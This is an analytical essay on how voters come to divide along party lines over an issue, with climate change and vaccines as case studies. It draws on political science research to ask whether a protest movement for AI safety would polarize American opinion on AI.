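In *Follow the Leader?* (2012), the political scientist Gabriel Lenz argues that voters adopt the policy views of politicians they already support. He uses surveys of the same voters before and after election campaigns, because a single survey can show that voters agree with their candidate but not whether the agreement or the support came first. *Voters' choices based on performance, not policy* (2012), the University of California, Berkeley's announcement of the book, reports that when voters learned during a campaign that their favorite candidate disagreed with them on a policy, they changed their view of the policy rather than abandon the candidate.

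Many researchers had concluded that heavy media coverage of an issue makes voters judge politicians by it, an effect called priming. Lenz (2009), in *Learning and Opinion Change, Not Priming*, reanalyzed four such cases and attributed the pattern to voters learning where politicians stood and changing their own opinions.

Voters can adopt a leader's position only if they know what it is, and many don't. Writing for YouGov, Lenz estimated that about half of American voters don't know which of the main parties is more liberal, after allowing for lucky guesses. Similarly, many Republicans in 2026 did not know that Trump put innovation ahead of safety in AI. If Lenz is right, when those who prefer safety find out, more of them will give up that preference than will turn against Trump.

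Researchers can rarely observe this, because parties seldom reverse themselves on a major issue, and once they do, it is too late to ask voters what they thought before. *How Political Parties Shape Public Opinion in the Real World* (Slothuus and Bisgaard, 2021) describes an exception in Denmark. Expecting budget cuts after the financial crisis, the researchers began asking a panel of citizens about possible welfare reforms before any party had proposed them. In 2010, the center-right government halved the maximum period for unemployment benefits from four years to two. In his New Year's speech for 2011, the prime minister proposed abolishing a popular early retirement program.

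*When parties change their position, voters follow*, from the researchers' own faculty, Aarhus BSS, gives support before and after the change on a scale from 0 to 1. Support for the benefit cut rose from 0.57 to 0.71 among voters of the two parties that had changed position. Support for abolishing early retirement rose from 0.69 to 0.87 among voters of the prime minister's party. Support among voters of other parties did not change. These averages were already above the middle of the scale before the change, but Slothuus and Bisgaard report that the parties also turned some opponents of the cuts into supporters. Slothuus and Petersen, in *Political Parties as Opinion Leaders*, found that the Danish public had polarized along party lines over the same period.

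The Danish result differs from Nicholson's 2008 experiments, in which a candidate's endorsement moved only the opposing side. Surprise may explain the difference. Afrouzi and Arteaga had people listen to speeches for and against immigration by Barack Obama and Donald Trump, or to an actor reading the same words. Hearing the leader rather than the actor made a difference only when he told members of his own party something they did not expect. On this evidence, another attack by Trump on AI "doomers" might move few Republicans, while his endorsement of strict AI rules could move many.

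However, people don't follow their party on everything. In *Priming Predispositions and Changing Policy Positions*, Tesler (2015) argues that when an issue gets attention, people with firm opinions on it use them to judge politicians, while people with weak opinions change them to fit older loyalties such as party and religion. Few Americans ranked AI among their top issues in 2026, and many probably held weak opinions about it, so they would be open to party cues. People with firm opinions, who might include a translator who has lost work to AI, might not follow those cues.

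Views on abortion are a clear example of firm opinions. Zaller cites a study that followed the same Americans between 1982 and 1997, as the parties moved apart on the issue. The correlation between their party and their view of abortion rose from 0.07 to 0.22 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect match). Some people had brought their view into line with their party, but others had switched parties, which women were more likely than men to do. If people came to care this much about AI, a partisan gap could grow partly because worried voters moved to the party that shared their worry.

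Leaders also try to anticipate what voters will punish. In 1963 John F. Kennedy told a journalist that the United States had no chance of staying in Vietnam, but that he couldn't give up the country to the Communists and then be re-elected. Zaller takes this as evidence that the public can constrain the cues it receives from leaders, even through opinions that polls don't detect. Likewise, a Republican senator who expects an AI accident before the next election has a reason not to mock people who worry about one.

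### Parties that choose to disagree

Even if voters follow their leaders, that doesn't explain why the leaders would take opposite sides. *Issue Evolution* (1989), Edward Carmines and James Stimson's study of race in American politics, offers an explanation based on electoral competition. Politicians who are losing on existing issues have a reason to raise a new one that splits the winners' supporters. Most such attempts fail. When one succeeds, politicians and activists usually divide by party first, and the public follows once the difference between the parties is clear.

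Civil rights is their main example. In 1964 a Democratic president signed the Civil Rights Act, and the Republican nominee, Barry Goldwater, opposed it. Many white Southerners, who had long voted Democratic, began voting Republican that year.

Democrats could have the same incentive with AI. Most Republican voters want safety to come before innovation, while their president is pushing for speed. A Democratic candidate could try to win over some of these voters by attacking Trump on AI, and would not need a protest movement to see the opportunity. Republicans could respond by supporting safety rules too, as Josh Hawley and Ron DeSantis have done, which would make the issue less useful to Democrats. So even when one party has a reason to raise an issue, the parties may not end up on opposite sides of it.

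Politicians may also have less control over this process than *Issue Evolution* suggests. In 2012, Zaller concluded that activists and interest groups drive much of it by winning influence over whom a party nominates. Feminists gained a place in the Democratic coalition despite resistance from union leaders and some civil rights leaders. Religious conservatives became active in Republican presidential nominations in the 1980s and congressional ones in the 1990s, in a party that had shown little interest in restricting abortion. The parties then offered voters a clear choice, and people who had joined a party for other reasons adopted its position. Zaller admits he has no strong evidence for this account as a whole.

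If that is right, marches may do less to divide the parties on AI than contests over nominations. A group that spends millions in one party's primaries to defeat candidates who oppose AI rules puts far more pressure on the parties to take a side than a protester who only marches.

### Risks that become badges of identity

The influence of party leaders doesn't easily explain why people divide over some dangers and not others. Americans don't argue about medical X-rays or high-voltage power lines. Genetically modified food bitterly divides the French, while most Americans eat it without noticing. Yet public fear crippled the nuclear power industry in the United States, while France came to rely on nuclear power.

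*Culturally Antagonistic Memes and the Zika Virus* (Kahan, Jamieson and colleagues, 2017) explains this pattern through group identity. One person's opinion about climate change has no effect on the climate, but it can strongly affect what that person's friends think of them. If an opinion has become a sign of loyalty to a group, people have a good reason to believe whatever their group believes. Following the group usually does no harm, because every large group includes people who can recognize good evidence, and different groups reach similar conclusions. It becomes harmful when arguments about a danger become full of contempt for the other side, as Kahan and colleagues think happened with the vaccine against HPV, a virus that causes cervical cancer.

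They tested the theory in the spring of 2016 on Zika, a virus spread by mosquitoes that can cause birth defects. Americans had not meaningfully divided over it. 2,400 US adults each read one of three news stories containing the same facts and health advice. One was purely about public health. Another opened with a warning from an environmental group that global warming could spread the virus. The third opened with a warning from an anti-immigration group that immigrants could spread it.

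Kahan and colleagues then compared people by worldview. Egalitarian communitarians want more equality and collective action, and tend to worry about climate change. Hierarchical individualists are comfortable with social ranks, want the government to leave people alone, and tend to worry about illegal immigration.

Among readers of the public health story, egalitarian communitarians were already more concerned about Zika than hierarchical individualists, by 0.45 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary). The gap was 0.75 among readers of the global warming story, and it reversed among readers of the immigration story, with hierarchical individualists more concerned by about 0.2. The first two gaps each have a margin of error of about 0.2, so the evidence that the gap reversed is stronger than the evidence that it widened.

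The global warming story widened the gap entirely by reducing concern, without any statement from a politician. Hierarchical individualists who read it were less concerned about Zika than those who read the plain health story, while egalitarian communitarians were no more concerned. *AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause* predicts a similar loss without a gain for campaigners who mix AI with other politics.

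Knowing more about science did not protect people from the effect. Readers with above-average science comprehension were 27 percentage points more likely to believe a false claim about an outbreak in Europe when fear of Zika suited their worldview than when it didn't. Among readers with average comprehension, the story made little difference to such beliefs.

The experiment is weaker evidence about parties and laws. Kahan and colleagues sorted people by worldview, and could not reproduce the results when they sorted them by left-right politics. The stories also had no effect on support for policies to fight Zika, which was already high and had little room to vary. Kahan and colleagues suspect that repeated exposure would eventually affect that support, but exposure to a single story could not show this.

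Both divisive stories also combined a contested subject with an advocacy group campaigning on it. Readers may have reacted to the group rather than to any insult to their way of life, which would fit Zaller's model just as well. Kahan and colleagues doubt this explanation because good reasoners should rely less on the messenger as a shortcut, yet the effect on false beliefs was largest among the best reasoners. They accept that the experiment does not settle the matter.

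A more general weakness is that the theory does little to predict which dangers will become badges of group membership. Kahan and colleagues think this happens largely by accident. The theory is therefore easy to apply to an issue that has already divided people but hard to test on one that hasn't, such as AI.

### What the accounts predict about a march

Suppose 50,000 people march through Washington to demand a halt to the development of the most powerful AI systems, and no prominent politician comments for a month. If people mainly follow their party, the march should have little effect on the partisan gap. A gap would open only once party leaders reacted, for example if Trump denounced the marchers or Democratic leaders joined them. The cause would be the leaders' reaction, so a laboratory accident that provoked the same reaction would have the same effect.

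Under the account based on party competition, the divide would also come after a delay. Politicians would watch for signs that the issue could win votes or split their opponents. A large march, a poll or an exit survey might each be such a sign, so the march would matter most if politicians learned something new from it.

If people judge risks through group identity, a partisan gap could open as soon as they saw pictures of a protest. Viewers who took the marchers for left-wing activists would associate worry about AI with the left, and some conservatives would start to worry less. Lee, in *Elite Opinion Theory and Activated Mass Opinion*, criticizes scholars who treat citizens as an audience that only listens to politicians, which is a reason to take such direct effects seriously. Zaller, too, now thinks that heavy and mostly favorable coverage of the civil rights movement probably changed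 opinions, so protesters can send messages of their own.

Experiments that show people a protest without any politician's response can help separate these accounts. Changing who marches could also help. Identity theory predicts that if evangelical pastors led the march, conservatives would worry more about AI and some liberals might worry less, as with the immigration version of the Zika story. If people mainly follow their party, the pastors would make little difference until a Republican leader took their side.

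## What split Americans over climate change?

People who fear that protest will divide the parties over AI often point to climate change. The comparison is useful because pollsters have asked Americans the same questions about the climate for almost thirty years. Their results show when the gap between the parties opened, which we can compare with what politicians, companies and protesters were doing at the time.

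Few Americans had heard of global warming before the hot summer of 1988, when scientists' testimony to Congress put it in the news. By 2006, 91% had (Guber 2013, *A Cooling Climate for Change*). Members of Congress had voted along party lines on the environment since the 1970s, but for a long time researchers found only a weak partisan divide among voters. As late as the 1990s, liberals and conservatives were about equally worried about environmental problems. They differed more when survey questions mentioned taxes or government spending.

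### One question, asked since 1997

Gallup regularly asks Americans when the effects of global warming will begin, and one possible answer is that they already have. *The Political Divide on Climate Change* (Dunlap, McCright and Yarosh, 2016) gives the share of each party who chose that answer up to 2016. The 2026 figures come from Gallup's *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S.* (2026).

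| Year of poll | Events around that time | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | Countries negotiate the Kyoto Protocol, a treaty to cut emissions | 52% | 48% | 4 |
| 2001 | George W. Bush takes office | 61% | 49% | 12 |
| 2006 | Al Gore's film *An Inconvenient Truth* comes out two months later | 70% | 45% | 25 |
| 2008 | Gore has won the Nobel Peace Prize | 76% | 42% | 34 |
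| 2010 | Congress is fighting over a climate bill | 70% | 29% | 41 |
| 2012 | The bill has failed | 65% | 40% | 25 |
| 2014 | Six months before a huge climate march in New York | 74% | 34% | 40 |
| 2015 | Six months after the march | 75% | 34% | 41 |
| 2016 | Barack Obama's last year in office | 75% | 41% | 34 |
| 2026 | Donald Trump's second term | 82% | 28% | 54 |

Each poll covers only about 1,000 adults, so the gap can move by several points by chance. The 1997 figures also vary by source. *Climate-Change Views*, Dunlap's 2008 article for Gallup, puts Republicans at 47% and Democrats at 46%. Either way, the parties were almost level in 1997 and about 35 points apart by 2008.

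Most of that early growth came from Democrats. Between 1997 and 2008 they became 24 points more likely to think that global warming had begun, while Republicans became 6 points less likely. Republicans' views of the news changed more. According to Dunlap, the share who believed that the news exaggerated global warming rose from 34% to 59%. Over the same years, though, the share who thought that most scientists believed in global warming also rose, from 39% to 56%.

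Republican belief that warming had begun fell by 13 points from 2008 to 2010. During those years, Obama and the Democrats in Congress were trying to pass a cap-and-trade bill, which would have limited total emissions and let companies trade permits to pollute. The drop looks more like a backlash, but Republicans were probably not reacting only to the bill, because Democratic belief fell by 6 points too and the country was in a deep recession. By 2012 Republicans had regained 11 of the 13 points. They then lost 6 again by 2014, when no major climate bill was before Congress.

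### Did the gap open before the marches?

The gap was already 40 points in March 2014. That September, hundreds of thousands of people joined the People's Climate March in New York. The gap was 41 points in March 2015 and 34 in March 2016. Activists had held smaller protests before, such as the 2011 sit-ins outside the White House against the Keystone XL oil pipeline, but the gap was slightly narrower the spring after those sit-ins than the spring before.

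In 2009 the angriest crowds opposed the climate bill. Dunlap and colleagues describe how Americans for Prosperity and similar groups, with money from wealthy conservative donors, turned conservative Tea Party protests against it. The main environmental organizations were working with corporate leaders, and some accounts of the bill's failure blame them for not building grassroots support. So the parties split over climate change while its leading campaigners were using a strategy close to the one that critics of an AI safety movement recommend.

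The school strikes of 2018 and 2019 are a less clear case, because the gap did widen in the years around them. Gallup also asks how much people worry about global warming. Between 2009 and 2016, an average of 49% of Democrats and 15% of Republicans worried a great deal. Since 2017 the averages have been 69% and 11%, so the gap has grown from 34 points to 58, and the rise among Democrats accounts for 20 of those 24 points. However, the gap began to widen before the strikes. Greta Thunberg, the schoolgirl who inspired them, first protested outside Sweden's parliament in August 2018. Gizmodo's *Americans' Views on Global Warming Are a Hot Mess*, on a Gallup poll from March of that year, already describes a widening gap and reports that Gallup attributed it partly to Trump.

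Pollsters disagree about whether Republicans have become more skeptical since then. In Gallup's polls, the share of Republicans who think humans are the main cause of global warming fell from 43% in 2016 to 28% in 2026, although the 2016 figure was unusually high. Pew Research Center's *Americans Are Increasingly Pessimistic About Avoiding the Worst Effects of Climate Change* (2026) puts the share at 21% and finds no change since 2016. Pew counts people who lean Republican as Republicans, and it let respondents say they weren't sure.

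The partisan gap was wide before the large marches began, so mass protest can't have opened it. Protest could still have widened the gap after 2018. Polls can't separate the effect of the climate strikes from that of Trump's presidency, but experiments that show people a climate protest can. The timing proves that an issue can divide the parties without mass protest, but not that protest is harmless to an issue that has not yet divided people.

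### Attention magnified the divide but did not start it

Prominence alone does not explain the partisan gap over climate change. In 1997, nine years after the 1988 hearings made the subject well known, voters in the two parties still gave nearly the same answers, differing by only 4 points. The gap grew to 18 points by 2003, although *The Politicization of Climate Change and Polarization in the American Public's Views* (McCright and Dunlap, 2011) describes the period after the Kyoto negotiations as one of dormancy. The candidates barely discussed the climate in the 2000 campaign, and then the attacks of September 11, 2001 and the Iraq war pushed it aside.

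Democrats and Republicans also seem to have split more when they paid attention to the issue. McCright and Dunlap pooled ten Gallup polls from 2001 to 2010. Among people who said they understood global warming very well, 79% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans thought it had begun, a gap of 42 points. Among those who claimed to understand it less well, the figures were 62% and 44%, a gap of 18 points. Guber found the same pattern in Gallup's polls from 1990, 2000 and 2010, where the parties divided only among people who felt informed.

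Zaller's model predicts roughly this pattern, in which attention widens a difference that something else created. The pattern isn't proof, because people with strong opinions may claim to understand a subject they haven't followed.

Climate change became prominent in many countries, but Rode (2021) describes the growing divide as apparently unique to the American public. In Britain, the main parties long agreed on the goal of cutting emissions. Something about American politics probably caused the split.

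### Democrats as the messengers

One possible cause is who delivered the warning. Al Gore had been a Democratic vice president and presidential nominee before he became the world's best-known climate campaigner. Guber finds it tempting to think that activists like him emboldened their opponents and made the issue more political. After Gore's film *An Inconvenient Truth* came out, the share of Americans who saw solid evidence of global warming fell from 77% to 59% by 2010, mostly because Republicans became more skeptical.

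The film itself probably did not cause the split. The partisan gap on Gallup's main question was 25 points just before the film's release and 24 points a year later, after it had won an Academy Award. If Democratic messengers were responsible, their effect must have built up over years.

Merkley and Stecula (2020), in *Party Cues in the News*, argue that messages from Democratic leaders caused a backlash among Republicans. They combined nearly 200 opinion polls into a measure of skepticism about climate science, yearly from 1986 to 2014 and quarterly from 2001 to 2014. They then used a computer program to measure how often news coverage carried messages from each party's leaders, along with other things that might have made people skeptical. Changes in skepticism, including among Republican voters, were associated with the party leaders' messages, particularly those from Democrats.

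Polls and news coverage alone can't establish that party cues caused the skepticism, because Democrats talk most about the climate when they are trying to pass a law, which is also when their opponents campaign hardest. Merkley and Stecula therefore also ran an experiment, in which they gave party cues to 3,000 Americans recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They regard the results as further evidence that the cues did cause it. Nicholson's experiments found the same kind of reaction, so the mechanism is plausible, but it is harder to say whether it was large enough to explain most of the climate divide.

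The 2008 election offers some support for this. Both candidates accepted that humans were warming the planet. Science News' *(Political) party animals* reported before the vote that Dunlap and McCright suspected electing the Republican, John McCain, might be the best chance of winning over skeptics. If Obama won and used the science to justify expensive policies, Republicans might fight them. Obama won, and Republican leaders in Congress did fight such policies.

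Several studies that looked for other causes also found that politicians mattered. *Elite cues, media coverage, and public concern* (Carmichael and Brulle, 2017) used 74 surveys to track public concern about the climate each quarter from 2002 to 2013. Politicians' cues, advocacy groups' campaigns, the weather and the economy all affected concern. News coverage did too, but the coverage itself depended largely on what politicians were doing and on the economy. Giving the public scientific information had no effect.

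Brulle and Jenkins conclude that education is not enough and that campaigners need political mobilization. But Carmichael and Brulle's result on advocacy groups does not show whether protest divides the parties, because they measured concern in the whole country, which can rise while the parties move apart.

*The great divide* (Carmichael, Brulle and Huxster, 2017) did examine Democrats and Republicans separately. Some of its results suggest that partisan media strengthened their own audiences' views, and that Republicans became less concerned about climate change when liberal media presented them with arguments about it. Major scientific reports raised concern among Democrats but not among Republicans. This supports the idea that people react against the messenger, although the messengers here were news outlets as well as politicians.

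Another study tracked the same people's climate beliefs between 2008 and 2011. According to NCEL, an organization of state legislators who work on the environment, those beliefs shifted along with the environmental voting record of each person's member of Congress. The researchers thought this explained the fall in concern during the recession better than the economy did. That contradicts Brulle's *Shifting public opinion on climate change*, which found that the economy was one of the two largest influences, along with politicians' cues. The influence may also have run from voters to politicians, if districts that were turning against climate policy elected representatives who voted against it.

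### Organized and well-funded opposition

Many sociologists emphasize the campaign by the climate movement's opponents. Driscoll (2019) writes that scholars agree a "denial countermovement" played a significant part in the divide.

McCright and Dunlap begin their history of the split in the early 1990s, when conservative foundations and think tanks, some with money from oil and coal companies, began to dispute the evidence for global warming. They promoted a small number of scientists who rejected the mainstream view, and American reporters, who wanted to present both sides, gave those scientists much more coverage than their standing deserved. After Republicans won Congress in 1994, the party's congressional leaders took up the attack. The Bush administration continued it, and by 2010 skepticism about climate change had become a test that Republican candidates had to pass.

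After the Kyoto Protocol, many fossil fuel companies, with ExxonMobil the main exception, stopped attacking climate science and began to advertise their environmental credentials. This angered conservative activists. The opposition had come from both companies protecting their profits and a political movement that objected to regulation, and the movement carried on when some of the companies withdrew.

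There is strong evidence that the campaign existed, but weaker evidence of how much it changed voters' minds. McCright and Dunlap's statistical analysis shows that Democrats and Republicans moved apart between 2001 and 2010, after allowing for education, income, religion and other differences. The analysis doesn't measure the campaign, so its results would be the same if Democratic politicians had caused the whole divide. Carmichael and colleagues observe that research on the campaign's effect through the media had relied largely on speculation. There is some experimental evidence that attacks on science can work. Druckman found in *Partisanship, Politicization, and Climate Change* that partisan identity, and especially the politicization of science, can limit the effect of telling people that scientists agree.

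The campaign and the politicians may also be parts of the same explanation. Dunlap and colleagues cite research on a network of large donors, led by the brothers Charles and David Koch, who funded organizations that supported Republican candidates and pressed them to take very conservative positions. If these donors changed what Republican politicians said, and the politicians changed what voters believed, a study of voters would find a strong effect from politicians' cues and no direct effect from the money.

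### Did conservatives simply dislike the remedies?

Cutting emissions usually means regulation, taxes or an international treaty. McCright and Dunlap argue that conservatives saw these as threats to free markets, economic growth and national sovereignty. People who hate the proposed solutions to a problem have a motive to doubt that the problem is real. If this motive were enough to cause the split, conservatives who heard about climate change would have come to doubt it without anyone telling them to.

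*Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)* (Tesler, 2017) provides the best evidence that many conservatives learned to reject climate change from political news. Tesler compared climate change with evolution, which many conservatives also doubt although scientists agree on it. Following the news was perhaps the strongest predictor of whether a conservative doubted climate change, but it had no influence on doubts about evolution. Conservatives who reject evolution seem to get that view from somewhere else.

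Tesler found that in the 1990s, before the media portrayed climate change as a partisan issue, conservatives who followed politics closely were more likely than liberals to believe scientists about global warming. Conservatives were no fonder of regulation then than they are now. Among the countries Tesler compared, the United States was the only one where political interest significantly predicted both more skepticism among conservatives and more belief among liberals.

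Conservative values probably still mattered. They help explain why Republican rather than Democratic politicians became the skeptics, and why their voters found the message easy to accept. But these values did not produce the divide before politicians and commentators had taken sides.

Tesler's work does not settle which politicians were responsible for the divide. One of his experiments suggested that Americans would be less skeptical if more Republicans in Congress believed in human-caused warming. That implies that Republican leaders could have prevented part of the divide, whatever Democrats said. Merkley and Stecula's findings imply that Democrats helped cause it by being so prominent. Both can be true, and the chronology can't separate them, because Democratic leadership, organized opposition and the prospect of costly laws coincided in 1997 and again in 2009.

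Once the divide existed, it was hard to undo from outside. RealClimate (2016) describes an experiment that gave Republicans a paragraph linking climate change to free markets, national security, poverty or natural disasters, attributed to either a Republican former congressman or a Democrat. Republicans tended to become more certain of their dislike of the subject. This doesn't contradict Tesler, because one paragraph from an invented politician is a much weaker signal than a change of position by the party's real leaders. But it suggests that finding sympathetic messengers is more useful before the parties divide than after.

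### How closely does AI resemble climate change?

On some questions, such as whether the risks are very serious, the partisan gap over AI is now about as wide as the gap over climate change was in 2006 and 2007, though the questions are too different for an exact comparison. Republicans are much more open to government action on AI than on climate change. Most think the government has done too little to regulate AI, while only 31% want the federal government to do more about climate change, according to Insurance Journal's *Americans Doubt Countries Will Do Enough to Tame Climate Change* (2026).

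So far, the AI debate has had no messenger like Gore. September's warnings came from inside AI companies, and some prominent Republicans have called for rules. This is the most encouraging difference from the climate debate, because the evidence that politicians' cues moved climate opinion is better than the evidence for any other cause. But the difference could disappear quickly. Once Democrats take over congressional committees, their chairs may become the most visible people warning about AI while a Republican president dismisses the danger. If Merkley and Stecula are right, a year of Democratic hearings could do more to turn Republicans away than a year of marches by people not associated with a party.

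Judging by the midterms, opponents of AI rules have plenty of money, as opponents of climate laws did. However, some AI industry leaders have asked for a slowdown, whereas the fossil fuel companies that softened their position after Kyoto mostly went quiet or bought advertising. The climate history also suggests that divisions within an industry offer limited protection against a partisan divide. If conservative organizations came to see AI regulation as a threat to free markets, they could keep opposing it even after several AI companies had accepted the rules.

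A carbon tax raises fuel and electricity prices for almost everyone and threatens regions that depend on coal or oil. Safety tests for the largest AI models would mostly cost a few very rich companies, so ordinary voters would have less reason to resist them and politicians would face less pressure to oppose them. The more campaigners ask for, though, the more AI policy would resemble climate policy. A long international halt to AI development would deny people benefits they had been promised and require the United States to accept a binding treaty, which is what conservatives disliked about Kyoto. Most Republicans already want the country to set its own AI rules.

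The harm from a warming climate is hard to see, because no single storm or hot day proves that the climate is changing. Only a fifth of Republicans think that climate change is already harming people. Carmichael and colleagues found that extreme weather did not raise concern in either party, although Gallup reports that national worry rose by at least five points in each of three years when most Americans noticed an unusually warm winter. People who notice unusual weather still have to rely on others to explain what caused it, and whom they believe depends partly on their party.

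Some harms from AI need much less interpretation. A worker replaced by a chatbot knows what happened, and so does a family living beside a new data center. That may be why opposition to data centers rose in both parties. The danger that AI might kill everyone is less visible than climate change has ever been, because there is no previous case to point to, so voters depend almost entirely on experts, politicians and activists to judge it.

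## How did vaccines become a party issue?

Democrats and Republicans used to give similar answers about childhood vaccines. *Beliefs about Childhood Vaccination in the United States* reports a 2009 Pew survey in which 71% of each party wanted to require them. In a 2015 poll, 61% of Democrats and 62% of Republicans called the science behind vaccine safety indisputable. Some surveys found Democrats more accepting of vaccines, but the parties were less divided over vaccines than over climate change. By 2026 the parties disagreed about several vaccines and about whether schools should require them.

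Americans had three public fights over vaccines as the issue became partisan. Different people acted first in each, so the fights offer some evidence on whether publicity, legal compulsion, activists or party leaders did most to divide voters.

### One quiet vaccine and one loud one

Hepatitis B and HPV are viruses that spread through sex and can cause cancer. In the 1990s the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recommended vaccinating all children against hepatitis B. States steadily added the vaccine to those required for school, without political controversy. In 2006 the CDC recommended the HPV vaccine for girls aged 11 and 12. Dozens of state legislatures considered requiring it, but only Virginia's did.

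In *A Risky Science Communication Environment for Vaccines*, Kahan (2013) blames the party divide on the way the HPV vaccine reached the public. Normally, state health officials add a vaccine to the list required for school, few people notice, and parents first hear about it from their pediatrician. Merck, which made the first HPV vaccine, wanted to establish itself before a rival product arrived. It asked for fast-track approval, which limited the vaccine to girls because cervical cancer was the disease serious enough to qualify. It then paid for a national campaign to have state legislatures make the vaccine compulsory.

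*A Tale of Two Vaccines* (Kahan and Landrum, 2017) says the choice of campaigners made things worse. Merck funded lobbying by Women in Government, a group known for supporting sex education and opposing restrictions on abortion. Religious conservatives had promised not to fight the vaccine's approval if states didn't make it compulsory, but they fought this campaign.

Merck had a conservative ally too. It gave campaign contributions to Rick Perry, the Republican governor of Texas, whom the religious right admired, and Perry ordered the vaccine for schoolgirls. The Texas legislature overturned the order before anyone received a shot under it. Journalists uncovered the contributions, then Merck's funding of Women in Government, and the company gave up. Perry's failure suggests that one prominent Republican is not enough to keep a cause from becoming partisan. It isn't a clean test, though,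 because Perry was easy to dismiss after taking money from the company that stood to benefit.

Experiments support part of Kahan's explanation. People who valued traditional gender roles and family autonomy tended to think the HPV vaccine's risks outweighed its benefits, while people with more egalitarian values thought the opposite. Balanced scientific information pushed the two groups further apart. Signs of group conflict over the vaccine also widened the division. In a 2010 experiment by Gollust and colleagues, the sign was a news report, but just the appearance of the fictional advocates who argued each side had a similar effect. Without such signs, Kahan would expect members of every group to trust expert advice.

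Kahan's groups, like those in the Zika study, differ by cultural outlook rather than party, but they too could divide over who the advocates seemed to be.

It is harder to say whether the HPV vaccine would have been introduced peacefully without Merck's campaign. The hepatitis B vaccine was for boys as well as girls, and it arrived a decade earlier, when American politics was less polarized. Rhode Island added the HPV vaccine to its school requirements through the ordinary administrative process in 2015, which fits Kahan's argument, but the state is small and heavily Democratic.

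Republican parents are now less likely than Democratic parents to vaccinate their children against HPV. The health research organization KFF (2025) and *The Washington Post* surveyed more than 2,700 parents in the summer of 2025. Among those with children aged 9 or older, 76% of Democrats and 51% of Republicans had vaccinated their child against HPV or expected to. Among parents of younger children, 79% of Democrats and 42% of Republicans expected to. Part of this gap may come from the pandemic rather than from the fight of 2006 and 2007, because Republican parents had also become more likely to skip or delay other vaccines.

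### California and the right to refuse

In December 2014 measles began to spread among visitors to Disneyland. California's Democratic legislature responded with a bill to end religious and other personal-belief exemptions from school vaccination, leaving only medical ones. Parents filled the state capitol to oppose it. Governor Jerry Brown, also a Democrat, signed it in June 2015.

Vaccine opponents did not clearly belong to one party. Some of the places with unusually many unvaccinated children were wealthy and liberal, such as Marin County, north of San Francisco. *The Politics of Covid Vaccine Hesitancy and Opposition*, which covers a later period, describes two kinds of vaccine opponent who need not be ideologically close. Some prefer natural remedies and distrust anything manufactured, while others see compulsory vaccination as another example of state overreach. Both may distrust drug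 companies, and online groups bring them together.

A law requiring vaccination gives people who object for different reasons something to agree on. Someone who thinks vaccines cause autism and someone who merely dislikes government orders can both demand the right to refuse. That demand is also harder to rebut with science than a claim about safety, because studies can't settle what the state may require of parents.

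The audit *Antivaccine Messages on Facebook* found the argument in wide use a few years later. Users often claimed that compulsory vaccination violated their constitutional rights. They attacked California's governor for supporting vaccines and urged one another to protest, sign petitions and phone officials. The audit shows what activists were writing, but not whether they persuaded anyone outside their own groups.

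The argument from rights appeals more to Republicans than to Democrats. Pew Research Center's *How Do Americans View Childhood Vaccines, Vaccine Research and Policy?* (2025) found that 71% of Republicans and 46% of Democrats wanted parents of young children to have a major role in vaccine policy. Democrats had also written and signed the California law, so its opponents could hope for more support from Republicans.

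Robert F. Kennedy Jr. eventually made that move himself. He came from a prominent Democratic family and went to Sacramento in 2015 to speak against the bill. He sought the Democratic presidential nomination in 2023, ran as an independent instead, endorsed Donald Trump in August 2024 and became Trump's health secretary. By January 2026, 65% of supporters of his Make America Healthy Again movement were Republicans or leaned Republican, according to KFF (2026).

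Yet the California fight did not split voters by party nationally in the years that followed, at least over school requirements. In 2019, four years after the protests, 79% of Republicans told Pew that public schools should require healthy children to have the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine. The figure for all adults was 82%, so Democrats can't have been far ahead.

Another poll hints at an earlier change. Gallup asks how important it is for parents to vaccinate their children. In 2001, TechTarget reports, 66% of Democrats and 62% of Republicans answered "extremely important". TechTarget's next figures are 67% and 52%, which it dates to 2022, but they almost certainly come from 2019, since they fit the 58% that Salon (2024) reports for all adults that year. If so, the gap had grown from 4 points to 15 before COVID-19. The California protests may have contributed, and so may Trump,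 who linked vaccines to autism in a Republican primary debate in September 2015, but the polls are too far apart in time to tell.

### COVID-19

At the start of the pandemic, in March 2020, roughly 85% of people in each party had a great deal or a fair amount of trust in the CDC, according to the Washington Examiner's *RFK Jr. vaccine changes have hurt trust, with even some Republicans wary*. COVID-19 was already the most prominent issue in the country, so the issue became prominent before the partisan divide appeared.

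Party leaders were already sending different signals. In late February, Trump predicted that the virus would one day disappear. Gallup later explained the partisan gap by saying that Democratic officials and voters tended to follow medical authorities' guidance, while Republican officials and voters were often skeptical of it (quoted in TechTarget). In April, crowds in Michigan and other states protested against lockdowns, and Trump encouraged them online within days, which makes it hard to separate the protesters' influence from his.

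The vaccine became available at the end of 2020, and KFF's polls show a partisan divide over it from 2021 onward. The divide opened before Joe Biden announced the most contested federal mandate, his vaccination rule for large employers, in September 2021, but the mandate gave opponents a new grievance.

*Is partisan conflict over COVID-19 vaccination eroding support for childhood vaccine mandates?* (Motta, 2023) suggests that Republicans may have seen more misinformation about vaccines, and that Republican politicians and partisan news outlets played down the pandemic. This fits the idea that voters follow their party. Trump's role complicates that idea, because his administration had paid to develop the vaccines and he boasted about them. Morning Consult (2025) writes that many in right-wing circles "panned" the shot once the Biden administration was distributing it. When Trump recommended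 vaccination at a rally in Alabama in August 2021, some of his supporters booed.

One explanation is that by then Biden had become the vaccine's main advocate, and Republicans were reacting against him. Democrats had shown some of the same tendency while Trump was president. In an October 2020 debate, Kamala Harris said she would take a vaccine that doctors recommended, but not one that only Trump recommended. Another explanation is that a year of messages playing down the virus had convinced Republicans that they had little need for a vaccine, and a few favorable words from Trump could not change their minds.

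### How far has distrust spread?

In 2013 Kahan criticized commentators who grouped vaccine refusal with doubts about evolution and climate change as a single "distrust in science". Hostility to vaccines was then rare in every large social group, and Kahan feared that treating it as a partisan position would help make it one. In an experiment by the Cultural Cognition Project, people who read a message that grouped the issues this way showed signs of dividing over vaccines as they do over climate change. Journalists who announce that AI is "becoming partisan" could cause a similar divide.

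After COVID-19, Republicans became more skeptical of childhood vaccines. Their support for requiring the MMR vaccine in schools fell from 79% in 2019 to 57% in 2023 and 52% in 2025, while Democrats' support hardly changed. The parties polarized through a backlash among Republicans. Most of the drop came before Kennedy took office, so he took advantage of a change that was already well under way.

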